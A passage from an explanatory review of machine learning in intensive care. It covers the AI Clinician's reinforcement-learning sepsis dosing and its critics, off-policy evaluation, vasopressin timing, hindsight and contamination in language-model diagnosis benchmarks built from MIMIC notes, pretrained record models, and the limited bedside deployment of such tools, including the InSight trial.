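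The correction works only if the records show who was severely ill. If doctors relied partly on signs that nobody wrote down, some of the distortion remains. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that no statistical test can show whether the data include every such factor, so clinicians have to judge. Comparing similar patients helps only partly. Basilakis and Dünser compared MIMIC-IV patients only with others who had the same syndrome and similar severity, but they say doctors' judgement and nurse staffing remain unmeasured, and they make no claims about treatment effects.

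### How the AI Clinician learned to choose doses

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a system called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician recommends a dose of both every four hours. It uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the sequence of decisions with the best long-term result. The team trained it on 80% of a cohort of 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions, as follows:

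1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, and sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values of 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and lactate. Each group is a state.
2. They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, including no drug, which gives 25 possible actions at each step.
3. They counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action.
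4. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died.

From these counts, a program calculates what each action is worth:

value of action a in state s = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + 0.99 · V(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved to state s′ after action a in state s, R(s′) is the reward there (zero until the end of the record), and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a low vasopressor dose gives the woman with pneumonia a 70% chance of reaching a state worth 80 and a 30% chance of reaching one worth 20. That action is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. If extra fluid leads to the same two states with equal chances, it is worth about 50, so the program recommends the vasopressor. It repeats the calculation until its choices stop changing. The resulting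 rule, called a policy, gives one recommended action for every state.

There is little data on each treatment choice. The training set had 13,666 admissions averaging about 14 steps, so each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action occurred about ten times on average. The team discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but five is still very few. If the true risk of death after an action is 20%, there is a 33% chance that five patients in a row will survive. A search for the best of many actions will therefore often pick one whose patients survived by chance.

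One exclusion rule may also have favoured vasopressors. The team tried to leave out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment by dropping those who had received vasopressors, had stopped them by the end of the data collection period and died within a day of that point. The rule removed only patients who had received vasopressors and died, so the drugs could look safer than they were.

### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody followed

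The team tested the AI Clinician's policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 ICUs in eRI, a private Philips database much larger than the public eICU database. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual care.

A formula from Gottesman and colleagues turns such values into death rates. If m is the death rate, T the average number of steps and γ the discount (here 0.99), then

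V ≈ γᵀ · (100 − 200m)

If the eRI records were about as long as those in MIMIC-III, the doctors' value implies that 17% of patients died, close to the 16.4% who actually did. The AI Clinician's value implies about 1%, or 8% without the discount. Even a drop to 8% is hard to believe, because patients with sepsis also die of cancer, uncontrolled infections and organ damage that no dose of fluid can reverse.

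The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses the results of one policy, here the doctors' past care, to judge another. Each past patient gets a weight:

w = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

Each patient's weight is a product with one factor for each treatment step. The factor is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors would choose it. The new policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. Patients whose care happened to match the new policy get large weights, and the others get weights near zero.

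If doctors chose the recommended action with a probability of 0.2 at each of five steps, the chance that a patient's care matched the policy throughout would be 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, which is about 5 of 17,000 patients. Over 14 steps, the expected number of full matches would be practically zero. The probability of 0.2 is realistic. In eRI, patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time, so both would match 21% of the time if the two were independent.

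To avoid this problem, the team evaluated a softened policy that chose the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time, which gave every patient some weight. But this policy still follows the recommendations at all five steps with a probability of 0.99⁵, or 95%, so on average about 95% of the total weight falls on the same five patients.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem with a similar policy, also learned from MIMIC-III. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 counted toward the estimate of its performance. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate came mostly from people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. With 25 patients and a true death rate of 21%, the measured rate can easily fall anywhere between 5% and 37%,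 which is too wide a range to show whether a policy is better than ordinary care.

Larger databases do not necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies for stroke on 44,894 patients from a registry. Its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, is

(Σw)² / Σw²

and it came to 93.6 patients, or 0.2% of the total. A common rule of thumb requires at least 10%.

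### The argument over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician paper also showed that the death rate was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the difference grew. Gottesman and colleagues found this U-shaped curve for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the death rate rises with the distance from almost any policy that recommends small doses. The learned policy's recommendations also depended on an arbitrary choice, the random starting point for sorting patients into 100 states. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients several times from different starting points, the recommended treatments agreed only 26% of the time.

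Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most of the AI Clinician's test runs, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the evaluation ignores hard cases, because a policy that differs from the doctors' choices for dying patients is never penalised for their deaths. They also criticised averaging measurements over four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the average may look normal, and the program can learn to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure.

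The finding most relevant to other hospitals is that patients in MIMIC-III who received 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended died nearly twice as often as those whose dose matched the recommendation, while in eRI the same shortfall made no difference to mortality.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients. They explained that the no-drug policy scores well because, when scoring it, the method keeps only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They said this bias cannot explain their own result, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. The explanation is correct, but it means that a policy can score well because the few patients who match it are healthy.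 Patients who match a policy with more vasopressors could also be healthier than their recorded state suggests.

Their other evidence is also weaker than it sounds. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so in the other 237, 5% or fewer had. They also simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and found a death rate of 22.47%, against an actual rate of 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce past care, but not that it can predict the results of care that patients did not receive.

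Komorowski and colleagues had better answers to other criticisms. Jeter and colleagues had built their own model, with one-hour steps, on 5,366 patients who all received both treatments, so their results do not show how the AI Clinician behaves. Komorowski and colleagues also replied that the MIMIC-III test set behind the fluid curves was small and noisy, and that the curves average each patient's error, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little appears to match the policy perfectly. The point about averaging is fair, but it also weakens the curves as evidence for the AI Clinician.

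Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, also co-wrote both of Gottesman's papers. The second, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), advises readers to ask whether the system had all the information that doctors used, how many patients the evaluation is effectively based on, and whether the system will behave as intended on new patients. It concludes that such methods are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments, and warns that a learned policy may fail in another hospital, or in the same one a year later.

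Later, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how ICU clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Their responses matter for any tool that doctors can overrule, but the study does not show whether the AI Clinician helps patients live longer.

### When to start vasopressin

A narrower question avoids some of these problems. In septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it. Each hour, the only choice is whether to start vasopressin, rather than which of 25 dose combinations to give.

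They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Pennsylvania hospital group UPMC. The doses below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU | UPMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Staff started vasopressin | 1,485 | 179 | 1,522 |
| The rule would have started it | 2,649 | 813 | 5,422 |
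| Median norepinephrine dose when staff started it | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Median norepinephrine dose when the rule would have | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Under the rule, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. After inverse probability weighting, the odds of death were 0.81 times as high in hours when the doctors' choice matched the rule as in other hours (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

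The team calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain this result. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio roughly equals the risk ratio, which here is 0.9. The inverse of that is 1.11, and the E-value is

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it made doctors 1.46 times as likely to depart from the rule and patients 1.46 times as likely to die, which are fairly modest effects. The data do not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and both could affect the timing of vasopressin and the risk of death.

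The result also depends on some arbitrary choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, the organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose. The team found no spurious link in two checks designed to expose one, which supports the result.

Problems with the records may have made the adjustment for severity less reliable. According to the study's data, only 225 of the 3,056 Boston patients were ever ventilated, while 55% of the AI Clinician's sepsis patients from the same hospital were. Patients in septic shock are sicker than sepsis patients in general, so the search probably missed most of the ventilated ones. In eICU, fewer than 1 in 200 admissions qualified for the study, compared with 1 in 25 in MIMIC-IV. Many hospitals in the Philips programme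 did not record drug infusion rates, as Komorowski and colleagues found when they excluded 331 of 459 ICUs from their test, so eICU may lack the data that identify these patients.

### What local habits make it impossible to compare

The potassium example had one hospital that treated every such patient at once, so its records could not show what a delay would do. The same limit applies to any comparison of treatments. For every patient record r and treatment a that researchers want to compare, they need

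0 < P(a | r) < 1

If an ICU's protocol requires vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min, its records can't show whether 0.15 or 0.50 would be a better threshold, because nearly every patient starts vasopressin at 0.25. The few exceptions don't help much, because a doctor who starts early has probably seen something worrying, and one who holds back may have decided that the patient is dying.

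The AI Clinician avoids recommending rarely used treatments, which is a sensible safety rule but limits the policy to what Boston's doctors did fairly often between 2001 and 2012. Doctors elsewhere who start vasopressors earlier, or use a drug that Boston's doctors hardly used, cannot learn from this policy whether their own practice is better.

Data from several hospitals contain more variety in treatment. In the table above, staff in Boston added vasopressin at less than half the norepinephrine dose that staff in eICU hospitals did. But if early vasopressin is common mainly in well-staffed hospitals, the staffing may explain the better survival. When Kalimouttou and colleagues added hospital and ICU characteristics to their analysis of UPMC, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01 that just includes no effect. The public eICU data include too few cases to test this hospital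 by hospital, since only 179 patients across 208 hospitals received vasopressin.

### Moving from Boston to Amsterdam

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to improve on rewards based only on survival, which score a patient who walks home the same as one who leaves on permanent dialysis. They used a language model to rate each patient's course on a scale of 1 to 5, based on the discharge summaries of 25,370 MIMIC-IV stays. Its ratings agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each treatment step, so that patients with better ratings had higher total rewards, and used a standard algorithm to learn a treatment policy from these rewards.

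AmsterdamUMCdb lacks carbon dioxide values, a score for long-standing illnesses and two measures of blood clotting, so the team could not run the original system on it. They trained a second version of the reward on the variables that both databases contain and applied it unchanged to 4,404 Amsterdam patients. They then trained new treatment policies on the Amsterdam data. The links between these policies and patients' outcomes were in the same direction as in Boston but weaker.

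The results suggest that the method can work in a second hospital and the reduced reward carries over to some extent. They do not show whether Boston's treatment advice suits Dutch patients, because the team did not test the Boston policy on them. Another hospital that wanted to use the system would also have to train its own policy, using data from thousands of its own sepsis patients.

Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's care was from the new policy's recommendations and whether a greater distance went with worse outcomes, after adjusting for age, severity and some other factors. In Boston, each additional standard deviation of distance went with about 1.6 times the odds of death. A random policy, included for comparison, showed only weak and inconsistent links. They did not include a policy of never treating, which had produced a misleading curve for Gottesman and colleagues.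 This omission is a weakness because the new policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so patients who received large doses are automatically far from it, and they are also the sickest. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations that do not establish cause.

### Imitating a randomised trial

In trial emulation, researchers try to avoid such errors by planning the analysis of old records as if it were a randomised trial. They write down who could have joined the trial, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcome it would count. They then find patients in the records who fit this plan, and use weighting to make up for the missing randomisation.

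The start of follow-up matters most, because a poor choice can make a useless drug look beneficial. Suppose 200 patients develop septic shock and vasopressin has no effect on them. Twenty die in the first six hours, before their doctors have considered the drug. Of the remaining 180, half receive it, and 18 die in each half. In a simple comparison, 18 of the 90 treated patients died (20%), as did 38 of the 110 untreated ones (35%). The drug appears to prevent more than 40% of deaths, but only because patients had to survive six hours to receive it. An emulated trial would start follow-up at the onset of shock for everyone. It would also count the early deaths under both strategies, giving vasopressin and withholding it, because those patients' care was still consistent with either when they died.

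The analysis by Kalimouttou and colleagues has several of these features. It starts at the onset of shock, checks every hour whether the doctors' choice matches the rule, and weights patients by how likely their treatment was. But MIMIC-IV makes part of the plan difficult to carry out. The team used only ICU data, so if a patient's shock began in the emergency department, the recorded start may be hours late. Vasopressin use has also increased over the years, and if other care improved at the same time, patients who received the drug would do better for that reason too. Because the dates in MIMIC-IV are shifted, researchers can adjust for the year only in three-year windows.

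Even a careful emulation cannot account for a sign of severity that nobody recorded, so the best check is a real trial of the same question. Randomised trials of vasopressin, including VASST and VANISH, found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the Kalimouttou study. But those trials did not test the rule, and no trial has established when to start the drug. Kalimouttou and colleagues point out that in VASST, patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit, though the difference between subgroups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.10). Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the Kalimouttou study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

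Trials support the AI Clinician's general advice, to give less fluid and start low-dose vasopressors earlier, more than its particular doses. Komorowski and colleagues cite one trial in which early norepinephrine controlled shock better and another in which patients' outcomes tended to favour less fluid. Neither trial tested whether choosing each patient's dose based on 750 patient states saves lives. Better shock control also may not improve survival, and Komorowski and colleagues note that treatments which improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes led to more deaths.

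## Do language models and large pretrained models avoid the problem?

A model trained only on MIMIC-IV learns from only one hospital. Two newer kinds of model start with much broader data. Large language models such as GPT-5 learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so what they learn about high potassium does not come from a single ICU. Pretrained record models learn to predict the next entries in the records of many thousands of patients before being given a particular task. Researchers hope that both kinds depend less on one hospital's habits. Pike's finding that observation patterns learned from many hospitals also helped at new ones gives some support for this.

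A general language model is not developed at the Boston hospital where MIMIC's notes were written, so testing it on those notes counts as external validation, provided that the test cases were not in its training text.

### What the Boston notes contain

*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports from Beth Israel Deaconess. Software replaced each name or other identifier it found with three underscores. The radiology reports usually follow a fixed template, and a discharge summary describes why the patient came in, what happened during the stay and what to do afterwards. All the notes use one institution's headings and abbreviations.

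The collection has no emergency doctors' notes from when patients arrived, so researchers usually take the patient's first symptoms from the discharge summary. Suppose the woman with pneumonia came in with a fever, confusion and a sore knee. The doctor who writes her summary ten days later knows what the chest X-ray showed, so he mentions the fever and confusion but not the knee. A model that receives only his opening paragraph still gets information from the X-ray, because the result influenced which symptoms he included.

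### Diagnosis tests built from the notes

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test built from these records. It covers 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The model receives the patient's history and requests examinations, blood tests and scans until it gives a diagnosis.

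Three open models based on Llama 2 gave the correct diagnosis in 46% to 55% of cases, compared with 40% for always answering "appendicitis". On 80 of the patients, with all the information supplied at once, the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below four hospital doctors. The models also often failed to classify a blood result as low, normal or high when the prompt included the normal range.

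Newer models score much higher, even on the broader test in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which also comes from Boston's discharge summaries but covers 19 diagnoses instead of four. The version in which models request information themselves has 10,000 cases.

| Model | All information supplied | Model requests information itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 90.4% | 83.6% |
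| Qwen 3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The last row suggests that the text contains much of the answer. Qwen 3.5 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored only 8 points below the best model when it was given all the information. Its score fell by 31 points when it had to choose the tests itself.

Both tests also select patients by their final diagnosis. Hager's 2,400 patients don't include people whose abdominal pain came from a kidney stone or whose doctors never found the cause, but a hospital's emergency department sees those people too.

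### How much the discharge summary gives away

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much easier these texts make diagnosis in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*. They gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for the most likely of 50 diagnosis groups. They then deleted every diagnosis term from the texts and repeated the test.

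| Text given to the models | Correct | Correct without diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint on arrival | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Emergency nurse's record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written by a language model, as in common benchmarks | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Accuracy was 20 points higher with the history section than with what staff had recorded on arrival, both before and after the deletions. Benchmark designers often check only that a text does not name the diagnosis, which misses words such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). Even a simple word-counting classifier trained on other Boston patients was right in 55.1% of cases when it used the history section.

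Hindsight may not account for all 20 points, because a doctor who asked the patient the right questions on arrival would have learned some of the same facts, and MIMIC has no record of those conversations. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit. They also tested six models that could order examinations, which scored 12.5 points higher with the discharge history than with the arrival record, but their ranking barely changed. Such tests may therefore be reasonable for choosing between models but poor at predicting how often a model will be right in an emergency department.

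The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. With the discharge history, one model was right in 45.1% of cases under the standard prompt and 26.2% under a differently worded one. A hospital that writes its own prompt can't assume it will get the published accuracy.

A correct diagnosis at the end of a stay also doesn't show that the advice along the way was safe. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed past cardiology admissions in stages, 96 from MIMIC-IV and 96 from a Chinese teaching hospital. At each stage, the models saw only what staff could have known by then. Among the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 76.2% of those from MIMIC-IV and 55.2% of those from the Chinese hospital included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of the failures in the Chinese cases, the model omitted an urgent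 step or reached a conclusion too early. The difference between the hospitals may come from the models, because the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only on the Chinese cases.

### Test cases in the training data

Developers of language models rarely publish a list of their training texts. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) warns that GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b may have been trained on MIMIC-III or on works derived from it. This could happen if, for example, a research group posted a derived dataset on an open website or a user pasted notes into a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations.

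If a share c of the test cases was in the training text and the model gets all of those right, while it gets a share a of the others right, then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) · a

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and a quarter of the test cases were in its training text, the test would show 85%. The error is larger for weaker models. At a true accuracy of 40%, the test would show 55%.

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's performance on public cases with its performance on cases that no developer could have used. Zhu and colleagues did this for DiagGym, which simulates blood test results and was trained on MIMIC-IV patients whom its developers did not identify. The simulated results kept 72% of the diagnostic information in real results for Zhu's patients and 70% for patients whom the developers had held back, so the comparison showed no sign of memorisation.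 The 15,748 people whom Johnson and colleagues withheld from MIMIC-IV could be used to test general language models in the same way.

PhysioNet's rules are meant to protect patients, but they also reduce this risk. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told users not to send the data through OpenAI's API or paste them into ChatGPT. It suggested Microsoft's Azure service instead, if users opted out of human review. The current rule, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends running models on the researchers' own computers. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure it keeps no data. PhysioNet also advises checking that the provider does not train on the data and that no employee reads them. It warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service can still log or cache what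 it receives.

The rules make the strongest models harder to test. Because of them, Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues did not run GPT-5.6 Sol on the Boston cases. Zhu's team ran only models that fit on its own server, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

The rules also limit what a hospital can do with a model trained on the notes. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks researchers to treat such models as sensitive and to share them only under the same agreement as the data. That agreement allows only scientific research. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* accordingly describes its model as a demonstration, not a product a hospital could deploy.

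### A model that writes possible futures

The second approach trains on the structured record and leaves out the notes. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the ICU records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham. It turned each record into a sequence of symbols for events, values and the time between them, and trained a model to predict the next symbol. The model takes a patient's record up to hour 24 and generates 50 possible continuations. If the woman with pneumonia goes on a ventilator within a day in 12 of the 50, her predicted risk is 24%. The same continuations also give her predicted risks of death and kidney injury, with no extra training.

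The team compared TWICE with the best of 144 conventional setups, which was gradient boosting trained separately for each task on summaries of the previous 24 hours. They then ran both, unchanged, on samples from MIMIC-IV and eICU. The AUROCs below are averages over the 17 tasks they could score at all three sites. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates.

| | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
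|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, TWICE | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| AUROC, gradient boosting | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Calibration error, TWICE | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Calibration error, gradient boosting | 0.013 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Recorded values available to gradient boosting, per prediction | 154 | 84 | 55 |

TWICE and gradient boosting tied at the home hospital and in MIMIC-IV, and TWICE led by 0.029 in eICU. The evidence for single tasks is weaker, since only 3 of the 34 differences at the new sites were clear after correction for the number of comparisons. TWICE was better in eICU at predicting discharge from the ICU and death in hospital, and worse in MIMIC-IV at predicting which patients would need more oxygen. At the home hospital, it had been clearly worse than gradient boosting at predicting death in hospital, so the ranking from one hospital did not hold in others.

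Both methods' AUROCs fell by about 0.09 in MIMIC-IV, although Beth Israel Deaconess is in the same city as Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. Part of the loss comes from incomplete matching of the records. About 13% of MIMIC-IV's laboratory results had no counterpart among Mass General Brigham's codes, and the team did not match procedures, imaging orders or diagnoses at all. AUROCs fell most on the two tasks on acid in the blood, from about 0.78 to between 0.53 and 0.64, because the laboratory codes behind the label differ between databases. Without those two tasks, TWICE's AUROC would still fall by about 0.08. The team did not train a model on MIMIC-IV's own patients, so some of the remaining loss may be because these patients are harder to predict.

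The eICU result probably overstates how well both methods work. Lyu and colleagues kept only the 133 of 208 hospitals that had charted heart rates and named drug orders for at least half of their stays. This excluded the hospitals with the sparsest records, where an imported model would have the least data to work with.

Training on more patients did not solve confounding by indication either. The team inserted treatments into records from Mass General Brigham and had the model continue from there. For patients with high potassium, adding insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the predicted chance of a reading below 5.5 mmol/L within four hours by 1.8 percentage points. Adding potassium chloride also raised that chance, by 1.3 points, even though it raises potassium. The model did better on side effects, correctly predicting that insulin makes dangerously low blood sugar more likely. Doctors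 rarely order a drug for its side effects, so those links are less confounded.

### Better than the last reading?

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, went in the other direction, from many hospitals to Boston. They trained a model on 140,473 eICU stays to forecast each hour whether a patient's heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level would cross the training patients' average in the next 6 to 24 hours.

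The most important comparison is with a rule that needs no training and ranks patients by their last reading. For example, if the average heart rate is 86, a patient at 84 is more likely to exceed it soon than one at 60. In eICU, the model beat this rule in 11 of 12 settings (combinations of a vital sign and a forecast window). In MIMIC-IV, without retraining, it beat the rule in only 1 of 9 settings and did worse in 2.

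In MIMIC-IV, the model's forecasts from later in the stay were still better than its forecasts from hour 6 in 8 of the 9 settings. But later forecasts are also closer to the event, so reporting only this comparison would have made the transfer look like a success. Even in eICU, gradient boosting using the same hours was slightly stronger overall. When Li and colleagues retrained everything on MIMIC-IV, adding their model's summary of each patient to gradient boosting raised the AUROC for kidney injury by 0.0035.

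### Pretraining helps small hospitals most

A hospital can also adapt a pretrained model to its own patients. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, pretrained a model on two of three databases (MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU) by having it forecast patients' later measurements from earlier ones, which requires no labels. They then trained it further to predict death, using a limited number of patients from the third database.

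The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. This measure summarises how many of the patients flagged as high-risk die. The first number in each cell is for the pretrained model and the second is for the same model trained from scratch.

| Database held out | 1,000 patients | 5,000 patients | 9,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 36.2 / 27.6 | 41.9 / 36.3 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
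| MIMIC-IV | 29.0 / 26.1 | 38.1 / 35.0 | 38.8 / 38.4 |
| eICU | 28.4 / 20.9 | 33.9 / 30.1 | 35.2 / 31.6 |

The gain was largest with 1,000 patients in two of the three databases, and it almost disappeared in MIMIC-IV with 9,000. The MIMIC-III row is the least convincing because that database shares a hospital and some patients with MIMIC-IV, which was part of the pretraining data. The eICU row is a fairer test of new hospitals. Jagd and colleagues did not compare their model with gradient boosting, which had matched or beaten larger models in the other studies. They confirmed that models trained on one database and used unchanged on another did poorly, so the benefit depends on having local patients whose outcomes are known.

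### Hospitals where nobody has tried them

Jagd's team works partly in Denmark and Li's in Switzerland, but both used data only from American patients, as did the TWICE team. Lyu and colleagues report that the CoMET model, trained on a larger pool of 118 million patients from 310 health systems, generally matched or beat conventional models on 78 tasks. A pool of that size should reduce the influence of any one hospital's practices, but a hospital with a different record system would still have to match its entries to the model's codes.

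The only hospital outside the United States and Europe in the studies described here is the Chinese one in Chen's replays, which included 96 patients from one department. Those replays ran language models on past cases, so no doctor saw the advice while treating the patient. Lyu and colleagues propose silent prospective use as a next step, in which a hospital stores each forecast before the staff act and compares it with what happens. Such a test would matter most where nurses chart vital signs on paper every few hours. TWICE's tests do not show how a model would perform there, because even the eICU hospitals, with 55 values per prediction, had regular electronic charting.

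## What happened when prediction tools were put to use?

A hospital that runs a model silently, as the TWICE team proposes, can measure the model's accuracy on current patients without affecting anyone's care. Few models reach even that stage. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult intensive care from July 2020 to June 2024 and placed each on a nine-level readiness scale similar to the nine steps Elbers describes.

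| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Developing a model, or earlier (levels 1 to 4) | 936 |
| Testing it in a setting that played no part in development (level 5) | 302 |
| Running it live with the results hidden from staff (level 6) | 5 |
| Checking whether it fits into the ward's work (level 7) | 5 |
| Measuring its effectiveness in use (level 8) | 15 |
| Routine use (level 9) | 0 |

Only 25 studies (2%) in the review involved a model running in a hospital. Of the 1,215 studies that built a model, 46% used a version of MIMIC, 37% used the hospital's own data and 6% used eICU. The review also included 70 studies of language models or reinforcement learning (the method behind the AI Clinician), and none of those systems had been used on a ward.

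The models that reached a ward were also used for different tasks. A third of the studies at the first five levels predicted death, but none of the 25 did. Thirteen of the 25 analysed images or video, and five predicted complications. Death is convenient to study with MIMIC because the label is clear. But a nurse can't tell what to do next from a high risk of death, while an alert for a particular complication gives at least some idea of what to check.

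Teams in China led 30% of the studies at the first five levels but only one of the 25. American teams led 24% of the studies at those levels and nine of the 25. Anyone with PhysioNet access can build a model on MIMIC, but a live test needs a hospital willing to change its software and routines.

The review probably undercounts the tools in use. Berkhout and colleagues counted publications, so they missed any hospital that uses a commercial product without publishing about it. They also excluded models intended for patients outside the ICU, such as hospital-wide sepsis alerts. But live use is rare in sepsis research too. Abbas, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients*, found 52 studies of sepsis models, and about five of them described live use.

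### InSight, from Boston to San Francisco

One of those few was InSight, a sepsis predictor from the Californian company Dascena. Desautels, Calvert and colleagues trained and tested it on about 22,600 ICU stays from MIMIC-III (*Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, 2016). InSight used the patient's age and seven bedside measurements, such as heart rate and temperature. At the hour of sepsis onset, its AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.803 for MEWS, a common early-warning score, and 0.609 for SIRS, an older checklist for signs of inflammation.

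The label had some of the weaknesses described earlier. Desautels and colleagues excluded all patients from the CareVue years, because MIMIC-III lacks many of the negative cultures from that period and the sepsis rate came out at 3.5% instead of 11.3%. They followed the method of Seymour and colleagues, but their paper swaps its two time windows, allowing 72 hours for a culture after an antibiotic and 24 hours for an antibiotic after a culture. If they also programmed it that way, a patient who had a culture on Monday and the first antibiotic on Wednesday did not count as infected.

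Dascena then adapted InSight to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Multicentre validation of a sepsis prediction algorithm using only vital sign data* (2018) describes a version that used six vital signs and 90,353 UCSF visits. Through transfer learning, the model reused what it had learned from the Boston ICU data when it trained on UCSF patients. On stored records, its AUROC was 0.92 for detecting sepsis and 0.85 for predicting severe sepsis four hours ahead.

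From December 2016 to February 2017, UCSF tried InSight in two ICUs with 32 beds. A computer randomly assigned 142 patients to two groups, and the hospital's existing rule-based sepsis detector monitored both. For one group, InSight also calculated a score from 0 to 100 every hour and phoned the charge nurse if the score passed 80. The nurse then examined the patient and called a doctor if sepsis seemed likely.

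| | Existing detector only | With InSight |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 67 |
| Average hospital stay | 13.0 days | 10.3 days |
| Deaths in hospital | 16 (21.3%) | 6 (9.0%) |
| Deaths among patients with a sepsis code | 8 of 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Deaths among all other patients | 8 of 55 | 3 of 45 |

(The last two rows follow from the published percentages.) Staff took blood cultures and gave antibiotics about 2.8 hours earlier in the InSight group.

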